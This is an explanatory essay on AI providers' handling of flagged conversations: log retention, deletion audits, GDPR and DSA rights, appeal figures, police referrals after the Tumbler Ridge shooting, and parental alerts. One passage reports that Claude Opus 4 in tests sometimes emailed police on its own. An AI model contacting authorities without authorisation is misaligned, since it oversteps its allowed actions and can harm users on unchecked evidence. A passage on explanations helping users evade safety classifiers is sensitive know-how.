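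The duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to give the newspapers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

The longer a provider keeps a log, the more likely it is that an order will arrive while the log still exists. If such orders come at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance that one catches a log kept for $T$ years is

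$$1-e^{-\lambda T}$$

If an order arrives on average once every ten years, the chance that one arrives while a record is kept is about 0.8% for a log kept for 30 days, 18% for a log kept for two years, and 50% for a score kept for seven years. The rate is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it. The same reasoning applies to break-ins to the provider's servers.

A court could still order a customer to preserve logs stored in the customer's own cloud. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI provider could also obtain the logs.

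When providers promise to delete logs, they should mention court orders, as Anthropic does in general terms. A provider that receives a broad order should tell the affected users promptly unless the court forbids it. Prompt notice lets users decide what else to type, although they can't take back what they have already typed.

### Checking that a log is gone

On its help page, Anthropic promises automatic deletion but does not offer customers a way to confirm it. A provider probably can't prove that no copy exists anywhere, but it can produce reasonable evidence of deletion.

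An auditor could open ordinary accounts, create conversations that contain unique phrases, delete them, and search the provider's storage after the deadline. If the auditor plants $n$ conversations and finds none of them, the highest failure rate $r$ that is still reasonably consistent with that result satisfies

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an auditor planted 300 conversations and found none of them after they were due to be deleted, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of deletions fail. Some of the conversations should trigger a classifier, so that the audit also covers the longer retention periods for flagged conversations. The result applies only to the places the auditor searched, so the search must include backups and the files used for training.

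A second way to delete logs is to destroy their encryption key. If the provider encrypts each customer's logs with a separate key, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies in backups. A business that manages its own key can destroy it without asking the provider. Destroying the key doesn't affect text that someone decrypted and copied earlier, or a classifier that the provider has already trained on the logs.

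Individual consumers might like a receipt for each deletion, but receipts would reveal flags. If the engineer deleted ten chats and received nine receipts after 30 days, she would know which chat the provider had kept. That would be harmless if the flag was a mistake, but it would tip off a real suspect. A provider could avoid this by publishing audit results instead of sending receipts, and by telling users about a particular chat only in the notice it sends after a review.

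## When a user asks to see or contest the record

Suppose the security engineer lives in Vienna and loses her personal account with an AI provider after several flags. She asks the provider what data it holds on her, why it flagged her, and whether it will reverse the decision. European data protection law gives her a strong claim to an answer to the first question. Her claim to an explanation depends on what the provider did with the flags, and a reversal depends mostly on the provider's appeal process.

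### What the provider must tell users in advance

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, places its duties on the controller, the company that decides why and how to use personal data. When a controller collects data from the engineer, it must tell her who will receive the data and whether it makes certain automated decisions about people. If it does, it must also tell her roughly how those decisions work and what they could mean for her.

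The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in September 2025 on the duty to name recipients. The Single Resolution Board, the EU authority for failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by the failure of Banco Popular. It passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without having told the writers that it would. The court held that the duty applied as soon as the Board collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify the writers.

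According to eucrim, the case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm De Bandt thinks the findings also apply under the GDPR. In *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, Constantin (2026) applies the findings to the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. By the same reasoning, a provider has to tell users beforehand that outside reviewers may read their flagged sessions, even if it removes names first.

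A privacy policy can meet this duty, and the ruling does not require a message for each flag. The rule for classifier scores is less clear. The CJEU has held that the GDPR's duty to inform also covers data that a company generates about someone, which seems to include a score. A provider can argue that it already told users about the scoring in its policy. The engineer can reply that she couldn't learn from a general sentence about safety checks that the provider had linked her to cyberattacks. The CJEU has not ruled on a case like this.

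### "What do you hold on me?"

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the engineer to know whether the provider holds data about her, to see the data and to get a copy. She doesn't have to show that the provider harmed her or took any measure because of a flag. The copy must not adversely affect other people's rights, and the GDPR's introductory text counts trade secrets among these. But it adds that the provider should not withhold all the information to protect those rights.

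| Part of the record | Her likely position | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages and the answers | She can have a copy | How much to remove if an agent also read other people's files |
| The classifier's score | It is data about her, so she can see it | Whether the provider may give a range instead of the number |
| The threshold | It isn't about her, but it may be part of an explanation she is owed | Whether the explanation must include the number |
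| The reviewer's note | She can see what it concludes about her | How far the reviewer's own rights limit this |

The reviewer's note is complicated because it concerns both the engineer and the reviewer. In the Banco Popular case, the CJEU treated personal opinions as inherently linked to the person who holds them. Mondaq observes that this affects requests for internal emails and similar records, where a company has to balance several people's interests. The engineer has good reason to want the reviewer's conclusion and the evidence for it, but she rarely needs the reviewer's name, so the provider can remove the name and give her the rest.

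If a user works through an operator's product, the provider may know her only by a scrambled identifier. The CJEU held that coded data can remain personal data for the company that collected them even if the recipient can't identify anyone. Whether they are also personal data for the recipient depends on the circumstances. The provider might therefore argue that its record of the identifier is not her personal data, although her prompts may well contain her name or her employer's. In practice she would have to start with the operator, which can match the identifier to her account. The operator should answer for its own files and pass her request on to the provider.

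### "Why did you flag me?"

The right to an explanation is narrower, because the GDPR guarantees it only for the automated decisions covered by Article 22. These are decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

The first major judgment on these conditions concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends this score to banks. A woman asked to see and erase its data about her, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The CJEU (2023) held that calculating the score was itself a decision, because the bank drew "strongly" on it. A low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation, and the bank would generally not have had one to give. Verfassungsblog (2023)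 notes that the CJEU's conclusion depends on the German court's finding about how banks behaved.

The engineer could face the same problem. If OpenAI warns an operator about her identifier and the operator closes her account, the operator may not know what triggered the warning, and OpenAI can say that it did not close the account. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, OpenAI's assessment could itself count as the decision if operators nearly always follow such warnings. A court would need evidence of how often they do.

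Article 22 of the GDPR forbids fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless a contract with the user requires them, a law authorises them or the user has explicitly consented. If the provider relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the user ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The rule is stricter for decisions based on sensitive data such as health information, which a self-harm classifier is likely to process.

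Permanently closing an account that someone needs for work is probably significant enough, but a visible switch to a weaker model for one answer probably isn't. Extra checks on every request for several weeks fall somewhere in between, and would affect a biologist with a deadline much more than someone asking for recipes.

Human review can put a decision outside Article 22, but approving whatever the classifier suggests shouldn't count as review. A regulator could test for this by checking how many flags reviewers uphold. In the earlier two-stage example, 500 of the 590 sessions that reached a reviewer contained no violation, so a careful reviewer would clear about 85%. If the provider's staff upheld 95% of flags, either the classifier would have to be much better than the one in the example or the staff would be deferring to its score. In the SCHUFA case, the score went to another company,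 so it is unsettled whether the same reasoning applies when a provider's own staff rely on a score.

### What counts as an explanation

The second judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a woman who couldn't get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, the company told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her information suggesting her credit was very good.

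An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get the formula, the value for each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding year to check the result. The CJEU instead held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

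For the engineer, a useful explanation might read, "We closed your account because of six requests in May for working attack code against named products. Requests for help fixing the flaws did not count." She could then point out that the servers belonged to her company and send the authorisation. A score of 0.97 and a threshold of 0.90 would not explain the decision, nor would a general statement that automated systems detected a policy violation.

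Telling users how different data would have changed the result, as the court suggested, would show attackers how to reword a request to get past a safety classifier. But the court offered this as one possible form of explanation, so a provider can instead describe the kind of request that led to the flag without identifying the words that raised the score.

The judgment also requires the explanation to match what happened. Repeating OpenAI's notice, which attributed account-wide checks to the current request, would not meet this requirement. Neither would citing a single message as the reason for a ban that resulted from a year of flags.

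Both judgments concern credit scores, and neither court had to consider people who ask for an explanation so they can evade the check. People do try to game credit scores, but evading a safety classifier can do more serious harm, such as helping someone attack a hospital's network. A court would probably allow more secrecy for a safety classifier than for a credit score, though how much more is unclear.

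### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) could give the engineer another route. Under the DSA, services that store information provided by users (hosting services) must give their reasons when they restrict content or close an account for breaking their rules. Those that also make users' content public (online platforms) must run a complaints procedure as well.

These rules fit fairly well if the engineer publishes a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with her own instructions, in OpenAI's public store and OpenAI removes it. If OpenAI closes her account over private chats, she has to argue that saving those chats makes ChatGPT a hosting service. The rules fit worst if a classifier blocks one answer, because the model generated it and she only asked for it.

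On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million for ChatGPT search alone in the six months to 30 September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* sets a January 2027 deadline for the extra duties that come with designation.

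The designation mainly requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to society, submit to audits and give researchers data. A researcher might use that data to study wrongful flags, but none of these duties requires OpenAI to answer an individual user such as the engineer. The duties to give reasons and handle complaints depend on whether ChatGPT is also a hosting service or a platform, and the DSA does not clearly place search engines in either group.

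*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries to personalise results, and that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform, though it acknowledges that scholars have reached no consensus. The Commission has also called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, but it meant that ChatGPT both answers prompts and can search the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) compares ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. It leaves open whether the Commission will ever designate ChatGPT's chat function separately.

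OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the chat interface as well as the search function, and tells users that they can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the DSA's complaints procedure. It also mentions out-of-court settlement, but does not list which decisions qualify. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accepts only that some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law. A European user who loses an account should therefore cite the DSA in her complaint, but she can't yet rely on it to apply.

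The United States has no general federal law that grants comparable rights to access and explanation. Some states, including California, let consumers ask for the personal information a company holds about them. An American who wants to know why a classifier flagged her depends mostly on the provider's terms and appeal process.

### Grounds for withholding a log

A provider that doesn't want to hand over the engineer's record is likely to give one of three reasons: the record would expose its detection methods, it contains other people's data, or an investigation is still open.

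The need to protect detection methods justifies withholding the classifier's rules, training examples and exact threshold, but not the messages a user wrote herself, or the fact of a flag once the provider has closed her account because of it. The score is harder to decide on because it can help an attacker more than a yes-or-no notice. The notice gives at most one bit of information, while a score with three decimal places can give about ten, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. The score also shows whether a new wording got closer to the boundary. The provider could instead tell her that the score was high or very high. An answer that arrives weeks later is also less useful for probing the classifier.

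A provider can't withhold the details just by calling them a trade secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR rules out a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

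This procedure suits safety classifiers well because an official can check that the engineer's flag came from the rule the provider named without making the rule public. But the authority would need staff who understand the systems, and it couldn't do this for thousands of users a month. The provider should first give each user a plain explanation and refer only those who dispute it to the authority.

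If a log contains other people's data, the provider is usually justified in removing parts of it before showing it to the user. For example, if an agent used an engineer's login to open a customer database, the provider can remove the customers' details and leave the commands. In an ordinary chat, the user will have typed most of the names herself, so there is much less to remove. The provider might have to withhold a whole document if nothing meaningful would remain after the removals, but that doesn't justify withholding the rest of the session.

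Of these reasons, only an open investigation can justify withholding everything about a flag, including its existence, because even a redacted reviewer's note would reveal that someone was investigating. The withholding should expire, and the 90-day limit proposed earlier, with a written reason for each extension, would work here too. A provider can't create this exception in its own terms. Under Article 23 of the GDPR, EU or national legislation can restrict the right of access if the restriction is necessary and proportionate, and that legislation must normally let people learn of the restriction unless this would defeat its purpose. Without such a law, a provider would have to rely on the rights of others, such as likely victims, and defend that choice before the authority.

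The provider should use the same wording for everyone, as with the assistant's answers about flags, so that a refusal doesn't reveal an investigation. Every reply could include this sentence: "The law sometimes allows us to withhold safety records, and you can ask the data protection authority to check whether we have." The sentence would be true for everyone and would give a wrongly suspected user a way to have the authority check. Including it would not excuse falsely telling a user that the provider holds no other records.

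According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, all banned users of its consumer plans can export their data, but Anthropic may restrict what they receive depending on the violation. Such a restriction makes sense for child sexual abuse images, which nobody should get back, but it would be harder to defend for the engineer's questions about her own server. The export and deletion options are on the same screen as the appeal form. She should export her data before she deletes her account, because afterward Anthropic may still have a copy of the flagged chats when she doesn't.

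### "Will you reverse it?"

The remedies depend on what the provider did. For a single bad answer or refusal, the engineer can click a thumbs-down button. OpenAI uses this feedback to improve its systems but warns that it does not immediately remove account-level checks. If her work has stopped, she therefore needs to write to support, which asks for a brief description of the task without passwords or proprietary data. That is sensible advice, but the person reading her request may have less information about her work than the classifier received. Support staff should look at the flagged session, with her agreement, before they answer.

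Trusted access addresses future flags rather than past ones. OpenAI lets security professionals who do authorised work apply for it, and eligible biologists may be able to apply if they belong to an approved organisation. Approval isn't automatic, and other safeguards still apply. In managed workspaces, the scheme covers only approved internal users, so a consultancy could get its own staff approved but not the clients who use a tool it has built.

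Approval would spare the engineer many false flags, because the provider would have evidence about her that a classifier can't get from a prompt, but it wouldn't correct the flags she already has. Innocent people would also have to prove who they are to do lawful work, which is reasonable for someone writing exploit code but much less so for a student asking about proteins.

A user who receives a warning from Anthropic can dispute it by email. For customers who build on its API, Anthropic bases warnings on violations across the whole account, so an operator may have to answer for requests from users it has never spoken to. If a user's own account is in good standing but their organisation is on hold, they can click a button to request a review.

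A banned user has to log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form. An early version of OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* told users to appeal by email or through support, and a later version directs them to an appeals form. The early version promised to reverse the measure if the appeal succeeded, but said only that OpenAI "may" notify users of its reasons, which isn't enough if the DSA's duty to give reasons applies. The early version also warned that misuse of the complaints process could lead to action. OpenAI should make clear that losing an honest appeal is not misuse, because an innocent user who has already lost one account has reason to worry that it might be treated that way. For British users, OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* gives a target of ten business days for reviews, though complex cases may take longer.

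These procedures mostly deal with measures that the user can see. The engineer may get her account back and still have six flags on her record that could count against her next month. The GDPR gives her a right to correct inaccurate data, but it is unclear how this applies to a score, which may accurately record the classifier's output even though the suspicion was wrong. A provider should avoid this dispute by marking the flags as mistaken, removing them from any count, and telling her it has done so.

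### What Anthropic's appeal figures show

Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals every six months. The latest counts cover the first half of 2026, and figures for late 2024 are included for comparison.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
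| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The number of bans rose about tenfold. The periods are not fully comparable, because Anthropic's earlier description mentions only violations of its usage policy, while the current one also covers its terms of service and unsupported regions. The share of appeals that succeeded was still only about 3.3% in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, and then roughly tripled. The share may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully or received better ones.

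It would be easy to read the last column as an error rate of 0.37%. But a mistaken ban appears in that column only if the user appeals and wins. Let $e$ be the share of bans that are mistaken, $a$ the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and $g$ the share of those appeals that succeed. If Anthropic reverses only mistaken bans, then

$$e\,a\,g = 0.37\%, \quad\text{so}\quad e = \frac{0.37\%}{a\,g}$$

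If every wrongly banned user appeals and wins, the error rate for bans is 0.37%. If a fifth appeal and half of those win, it is 3.7%. If only 5% appeal and half of those win, it is about 15%. About 3.5% of all banned users appealed, but the published figures don't show how many of the wrongly banned did. Someone who lost months of work would almost certainly appeal, while someone who had tried Claude twice might not bother. Anthropic may also have reversed some correct bans as a second chance, in which case the true rate would be lower than these estimates.

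The total can also combine groups with very different error rates. For example, Anthropic's figures don't rule out that 11 million of the bans correctly hit fake accounts that fraudsters had created in bulk, while 400,000 hit ordinary people, 40,000 of them by mistake. Only 0.35% of all bans would then be mistaken, but an ordinary person's ban would have a 10% chance of being wrong.

The share of appeals that succeed is no better as a measure. Fraudsters can use a script to file appeals, which adds hopeless cases and lowers the share. A careless reviewer who rejects nearly everything also lowers it. Neither share includes flags that led to extra checks, a weaker model or a longer retention period, because those users never lost an account.

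A provider could measure its error rate directly by picking bans at random and having reviewers who don't know the original decision judge them again. If they found 30 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the true rate would probably be between about 2% and 4%. The provider should draw separate samples for fake accounts, security work, biology and the other main reasons for a ban, and publish each result. It should do the same for flags that never led to a ban, since those users are the least likely to appeal.

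## Telling police, parents and other outsiders

Suppose that a reviewer reads the security engineer's flagged session and finds a sentence unrelated to code: "My manager laughed at me again, and one day he'll be sorry." The engineer may be planning to hurt him or to resign. The provider has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company.

### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company would handle the remark. Automated tools detect it first, including classifiers, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in her behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, treat it as a violation or pass it to staff who investigate further and assess the risk using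 structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The statement says the structured criteria are flexible, because someone can be dangerous without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack. It doesn't list the criteria. The engineer's remark points to a target but gives no means or time. A reviewer would probably dismiss it unless other sessions showed her asking about his home address or how to buy a gun.

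That test concerns harm to others. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

Anthropic and Google publish looser rules, which don't require the danger to be imminent. Anthropic's privacy policy lets it disclose personal data if it decides this is necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Google's policy on government requests lets it give information to an agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm, and gives school shootings and suicide prevention as examples. Both rules only permit disclosure, while OpenAI says it notifies the police once its threshold is met.

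An agent with an email tool could also contact the police itself. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes did this in tests when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing. Under its constitution, Claude should now basically rule out unauthorised reporting. This is sensible because the agent usually can't check whether the evidence is genuine, while a provider's reviewers can at least look at the rest of the account.

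### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that the attack also injured 25 people. The death toll of nine given in some accounts includes the shooter.

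In June 2025, eight months before the school shooting, OpenAI identified the suspect's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. It considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but banned the account instead. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026), the company says its threshold for a referral required credible or imminent planning, which it had not found. It contacted the RCMP only after the shooting.

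According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that an OpenAI safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it. They claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. His denial does not address whether the safety team recommended a referral.

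The plaintiffs also say Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban. If so, she learned from the ban that OpenAI had noticed her, while the police still knew nothing. A provider that bans someone for planning violence has already tipped them off, so it can't cite that risk as a reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. By then OpenAI had changed its procedures. On 26 February, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) reported the company's claim that it would have referred the case to the police under its new rules. OpenAI also said it had improved how it escalates threats and detects repeat offenders.

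The threshold in OpenAI's April statement still requires an "imminent and credible" risk. OpenAI seems to have mostly changed how reviewers apply those words, which outsiders can't see. It could have an auditor apply the new criteria to a sample of old cases and publish how many more of them it would have referred.

Families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April. Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Later that month, British Columbia and the local school district also sued OpenAI and Altman in California. They want changes to ChatGPT, the shooter's chat logs, and damages that would cover the emergency response and a new school, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

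The province disputes OpenAI's argument that it was respecting the shooter's privacy. The privacy policy that applied to Canadians in June 2025 allowed OpenAI to share data with the authorities to protect the public, and OpenAI had her name, email address and approximate location. OpenAI's own terms therefore did not prevent a report, but the courts still have to decide whether it had a legal duty to make one.

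The lawsuits also concern ChatGPT's answers. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, describes the allegation that the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack. OpenAI could lose on that point even if a court found its decision about whether to tell the police reasonable.

Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police might have visited her and found no grounds to act. It is also hard to judge the decision not to report without seeing the logs or knowing how many owners of similar accounts that OpenAI banned that month never hurt anyone.

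However, the requirement of imminence looks like a mistake. It suits emergency calls, where officers have to leave at once, but it excludes almost anyone who plans months ahead. A provider could keep that test for emergency calls and send credible but less urgent cases to a police threat-assessment team, which has time to make enquiries before visiting anyone.

### When the warning is wrong

A lower threshold would send more innocent people to the police. Let $p$ be the chance that a user who looks dangerous would really attack, $s$ the chance that a report stops the attack, $H$ the harm of an attack and $C$ the harm that a report does to an innocent user. Reporting does more good than harm if

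$$p\,s\,H > (1-p)\,C$$

Suppose that an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a mistaken police visit, and that one report in five stops a real attacker. Reporting is worthwhile once $p$, the probability that the user will carry out an attack, passes about 0.5%. If a provider reported 10,000 users at that probability, it would report 50 attackers, stop ten attacks and send the police to 9,950 people who would not have hurt anyone.

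These numbers are invented, and a mass shooting may be far more than 1,000 times as harmful as a visit. But some visits go badly wrong. The calculation also leaves out that police who get 199 false reports for every real one may stop taking them seriously, and that people who hear about the visits may stop confiding in the assistant. Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor, supports notifying the police in some cases but warns that reporting every suspicious message could overwhelm human reviewers (The AZB, *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility*). Matthew Trail, a legal scholar at Goethe University, objects to any use of chatbots to predict crimes.

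The best-documented mistakes come from older scanning systems. In 2022, Kashmir Hill described in the New York Times how a San Francisco father had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google flagged the photos as child abuse, reported him and closed his account. He lost his phone number and email address with the account, so the police investigator could not reach him. The police concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google did not restore the account.

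Software that monitors schoolchildren's accounts makes similar mistakes. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that one such product had sent a Kansas school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, almost two-thirds of which officials considered non-issues. In Tennessee, an alert about a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke led to her arrest, a strip search and a night in a cell.

But the same kind of software may have saved a life. Head Topics' *Lawsuit* summarises a complaint filed in November 2026 against Google over its Gemini chatbot. A school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral" that a 13-year-old had written on her school laptop, and her parents intervened that evening. The complaint, whose claims no court has tested, alleges that she had been discussing self-harm with Gemini for more than three months without any alert reaching her parents or the school.

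A reviewer can prevent some mistakes by reading the user's own words. This matters more now that ChatGPT can carry a warning from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short model-written notes about earlier signs of danger that OpenAI keeps for a limited time. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, so some contained errors. OpenAI describes them as a way to make ChatGPT's answers more careful. An error in a summary used that way might make one answer too cautious, but if it were repeated in a police report, an officer could receive a report of a threat the user never made.

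### The therapist's duty to protect

American therapists have faced this conflict since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

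In 1976, the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or should determine by the standards of their profession, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. Other states adopted different versions of this rule, and California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

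The words "should determine" make the case attractive to people suing an AI provider. Under that standard, a company couldn't defend itself just by saying it had decided the risk was too low. It would have to show that a competent reviewer could have reached the same decision.

Reviewers of AI conversations differ from therapists in ways that weaken the comparison, though. A therapist knows the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and can change the treatment or arrange a hospital bed. A reviewer has only the text, which may be part of a novel. Courts can also hold therapists to the established standards of their profession, but reviewers have no similar standards yet.

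AI providers also have far more users than a therapist has clients. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users. If one in a million wrote something each week that seemed to threaten a particular person, its reviewers would have more than 1,000 such cases a week. But the provider can search months of word-for-word records, so it sometimes has better evidence than a therapist working from notes.

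Duties to warn like the one in *Tarasoff* may also discourage people from confiding. In a 2014 paper in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states before and after they introduced such duties, and estimated that mandatory ones increased homicides by 5%. Dangerous patients may have hidden their thoughts or avoided treatment, and therapists may have turned them away. A single study of this kind can't settle the matter, because the states may also have differed in ways his model missed. But it is a good reason to keep any reporting rule narrow and explain it clearly, so that people who only want to talk about violent thoughts know they can.

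### Parents and chosen contacts

A parent can often help when the police would only frighten a teenager. OpenAI lets parents link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's if the teenager agrees. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), parents can't read the conversations by default. If OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, the company may notify the parent, but it shares only what a parent or emergency responder needs to protect the teenager.

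OpenAI has since widened these notices. In July 2026, it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update to its *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* ("Introducing parental controls"). The change is not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. In August, OpenAI added notices about eating disorders. Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but OpenAI tells the parent if they do, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*.

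Tests have found that the notices can arrive late or not at all. An earlier assessment by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's online safety, found that they often came more than 24 hours late. In October 2026, its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published a larger test, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account got an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. In total, 450 prompts triggered two parent alerts (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026).

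The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI had a different explanation. It told NPR that linking takes several hours to activate, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). Much of the testing may therefore have ended before the alerts were switched on, which could explain why only the older accounts produced them. It would also mean that parents have no protection for several hours after linking, and OpenAI should tell them this on the linking screen.

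A second test avoided this problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (now the Center for Countering Digital Harm) published it in November as *Safety Not Found*. The researchers set up four pairs of accounts, in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, each with a supposed 13-year-old and a parent. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports that they waited at least a day after linking the accounts, then asked 30 questions from each teen account about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse.

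The British and Irish parents got a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian parents got none, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. No parent got a warning about eating disorders. OpenAI told reporters that the researchers' method does not reflect typical use, according to Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un “adolescente”*.

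Four pairs are too few to estimate how often alerts fail. Two failures in four are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, and the difference between countries could easily be chance. The test does show that waiting a day doesn't guarantee an alert. Human reviewers decide whether to contact a parent, so OpenAI could check its records to see whether the two cases without alerts reached a reviewer. Parents who have been promised alerts may assume that no alert means nothing is wrong, so OpenAI should tell them how often alerts fail in its own tests.

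A notice could also put a child in danger if the parent on the linked account is abusing them. The AZB mentions an Australian study which found that children may be more comfortable reporting sexual abuse to a chatbot than to a responsible adult. Before notifying a parent, reviewers should check whether the conversation gives any reason to fear that parent, and contact child-protection services instead if it does. Otherwise, the teenager should see the same notice at the same time as the parent. They will probably find out anyway, and are likely to trust the assistant less if they hear about it from an angry parent.

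In April 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact to notify when they may need support. This avoids most of the privacy problem because the user has agreed in advance and picked the person. The provider should tell the contact that an alert is not a diagnosis, and make it easy for the user to change the contact, for example after a divorce.

### Required reports, emergencies and court orders

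US law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports on to the police. Providers don't have to search for such material, but OpenAI does. It reported 947 cases in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. More users and more image uploads could account for much of that increase. OpenAI's community safety statement gives no comparable count of referrals for violence.

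With so many reports, accurate detection matters. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) describes a classifier that OpenAI developed with NCMEC. In early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones. Its flags are therefore $1/0.52 \approx 1.9$ times as precise, and reviewers look at far fewer innocent family photos.

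Section 2258A, unlike the rule for banks, does not appear to forbid a provider from telling the user about a report. OpenAI tells users part of what has happened. If someone asks ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material, OpenAI ends the conversation, shows a warning that points to specialist support, and may suspend the account. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* adds that the suspension email gives the reason for the suspension and its length. OpenAI also hides the chat from the user's history, which is understandable, but means that a user the classifier has wrongly flagged has to appeal from memory.

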